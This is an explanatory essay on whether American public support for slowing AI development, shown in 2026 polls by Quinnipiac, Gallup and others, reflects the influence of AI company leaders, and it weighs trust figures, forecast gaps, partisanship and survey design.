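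The public did not need to trust the leaders to agree with them. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, only 24 per cent had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74 per cent had little or none. The same poll asked what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. At least half the public must therefore have wanted a slower pace without trusting the people who had just asked for one:

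- 30 + 47 − 24 = 53 per cent

The low trust figure makes it less likely that people came to support slower development out of respect for Amodei or Altman. People can still learn from a speaker they distrust, though, particularly from a warning about the speaker's own product, and a question about "leaders of AI companies" in general might miss a good opinion of one of them. Trust in business is not much higher. Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent the year before.

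In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. This policy is close to what Amodei and Altman had requested, and to what Gary Marcus, several senators and many campaigners had wanted for years. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

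Some reporters went further and treated fear of AI as evidence that people had believed the companies. Four days after Amodei's essay, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported on a Politico survey. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) noted that the result followed warnings from industry figures. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) presented it as a sign that most Americans were "buying" what AI leaders said.

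A single poll taken after a warning can't show whether the warning changed opinion, because that requires answers to the same question from before. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. In September, 53 per cent expected more harm, little changed from March, although the attack on Hugging Face and the leaders' appeals had both happened in between. This is evidence against a big shift in opinion, but it isn't conclusive, because someone could become more afraid of extinction and still find a chatbot useful at work.

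### Forecasts that the public did not share

AI leaders have also predicted very rapid progress for years. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with actual results. Company leaders had slightly overestimated progress, AI experts had underestimated it, and the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) had underestimated it the most.

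The public made larger mistakes than the leaders did, and in the opposite direction, so it had not simply adopted their forecasts.

Forecasts about AI's wider effects differ in a similar way. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a project by Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and others, regularly collects predictions from 339 experts and surveys members of the public. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) compares some of the two groups' answers.

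| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars' share of US rides booked by app, end of 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Share of papers in three sciences that involve AI, 2030 | 30% | 20% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs from AI discoveries, 2040 | 25% | 15% |

Experts gave a 63 per cent chance that AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the century" such as electricity or the car, and the public thought this less likely. The panel's public members had mostly taken part in earlier research and were unusually engaged, so people who pay less attention might be even further from the leaders' view.

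Many people who underestimated AI progress must have heard the leaders' predictions and discounted them. Ignorance doesn't fully explain their errors, because superforecasters follow the news closely and were as far off as the public. People who knew how slowly factories adopted electric motors, or who remembered earlier promises about self-driving cars, had a reasonable basis for expecting delay. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

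These findings don't rule out some influence by AI leaders. Without their statements, the public might have expected even less progress. People may also accept the leaders' warnings but not their timelines, believing that AI could be catastrophic while expecting little change by 2030.

### Why agreement is weak evidence of influence

AI leaders may have agreed with the public because they were following public opinion. Companies and their lobbyists read polls, and pollsters had been reporting for months that most Americans wanted slower AI development by the time Amodei called for it. A chief executive has a reason to say something popular when he is about to sell shares and three-quarters of the country distrusts his industry.

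The public and the leaders could also have reacted to the same events, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Popular culture is another shared source. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, was worried about self-driving trucks and brought up the film *Terminator*. Some of the people who told Cheng and colleagues that AI was like a robot also mentioned the film.

Political parties may influence public views of AI more than company leaders do. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Republicans also cared more than Democrats did about competing with China, which is President Trump's main argument against slowing down. Some Republicans may have taken their view from the president, and others may have held it already.

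Part of the agreement may result from how pollsters conduct their surveys. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) review the research in North America and Europe and warn that results depend heavily on how a question is worded, who answers it and when. They also find that too few good surveys repeat the same questions over time.

A survey that followed the same people before and after a chief executive's speech could better measure its effect. Suppose that, before the speech, 58 per cent of the people who will hear about it want slower development, compared with 50 per cent of those who won't. Afterwards the figures are 64 and 54 per cent. A single poll taken after the speech would show a ten-point gap, and a reporter might attribute all of it to the speech. But eight of those points were there before, so the speech can explain only about two. The pollster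 should also ask about a distinctive proposal, such as giving evaluators employee-like access.
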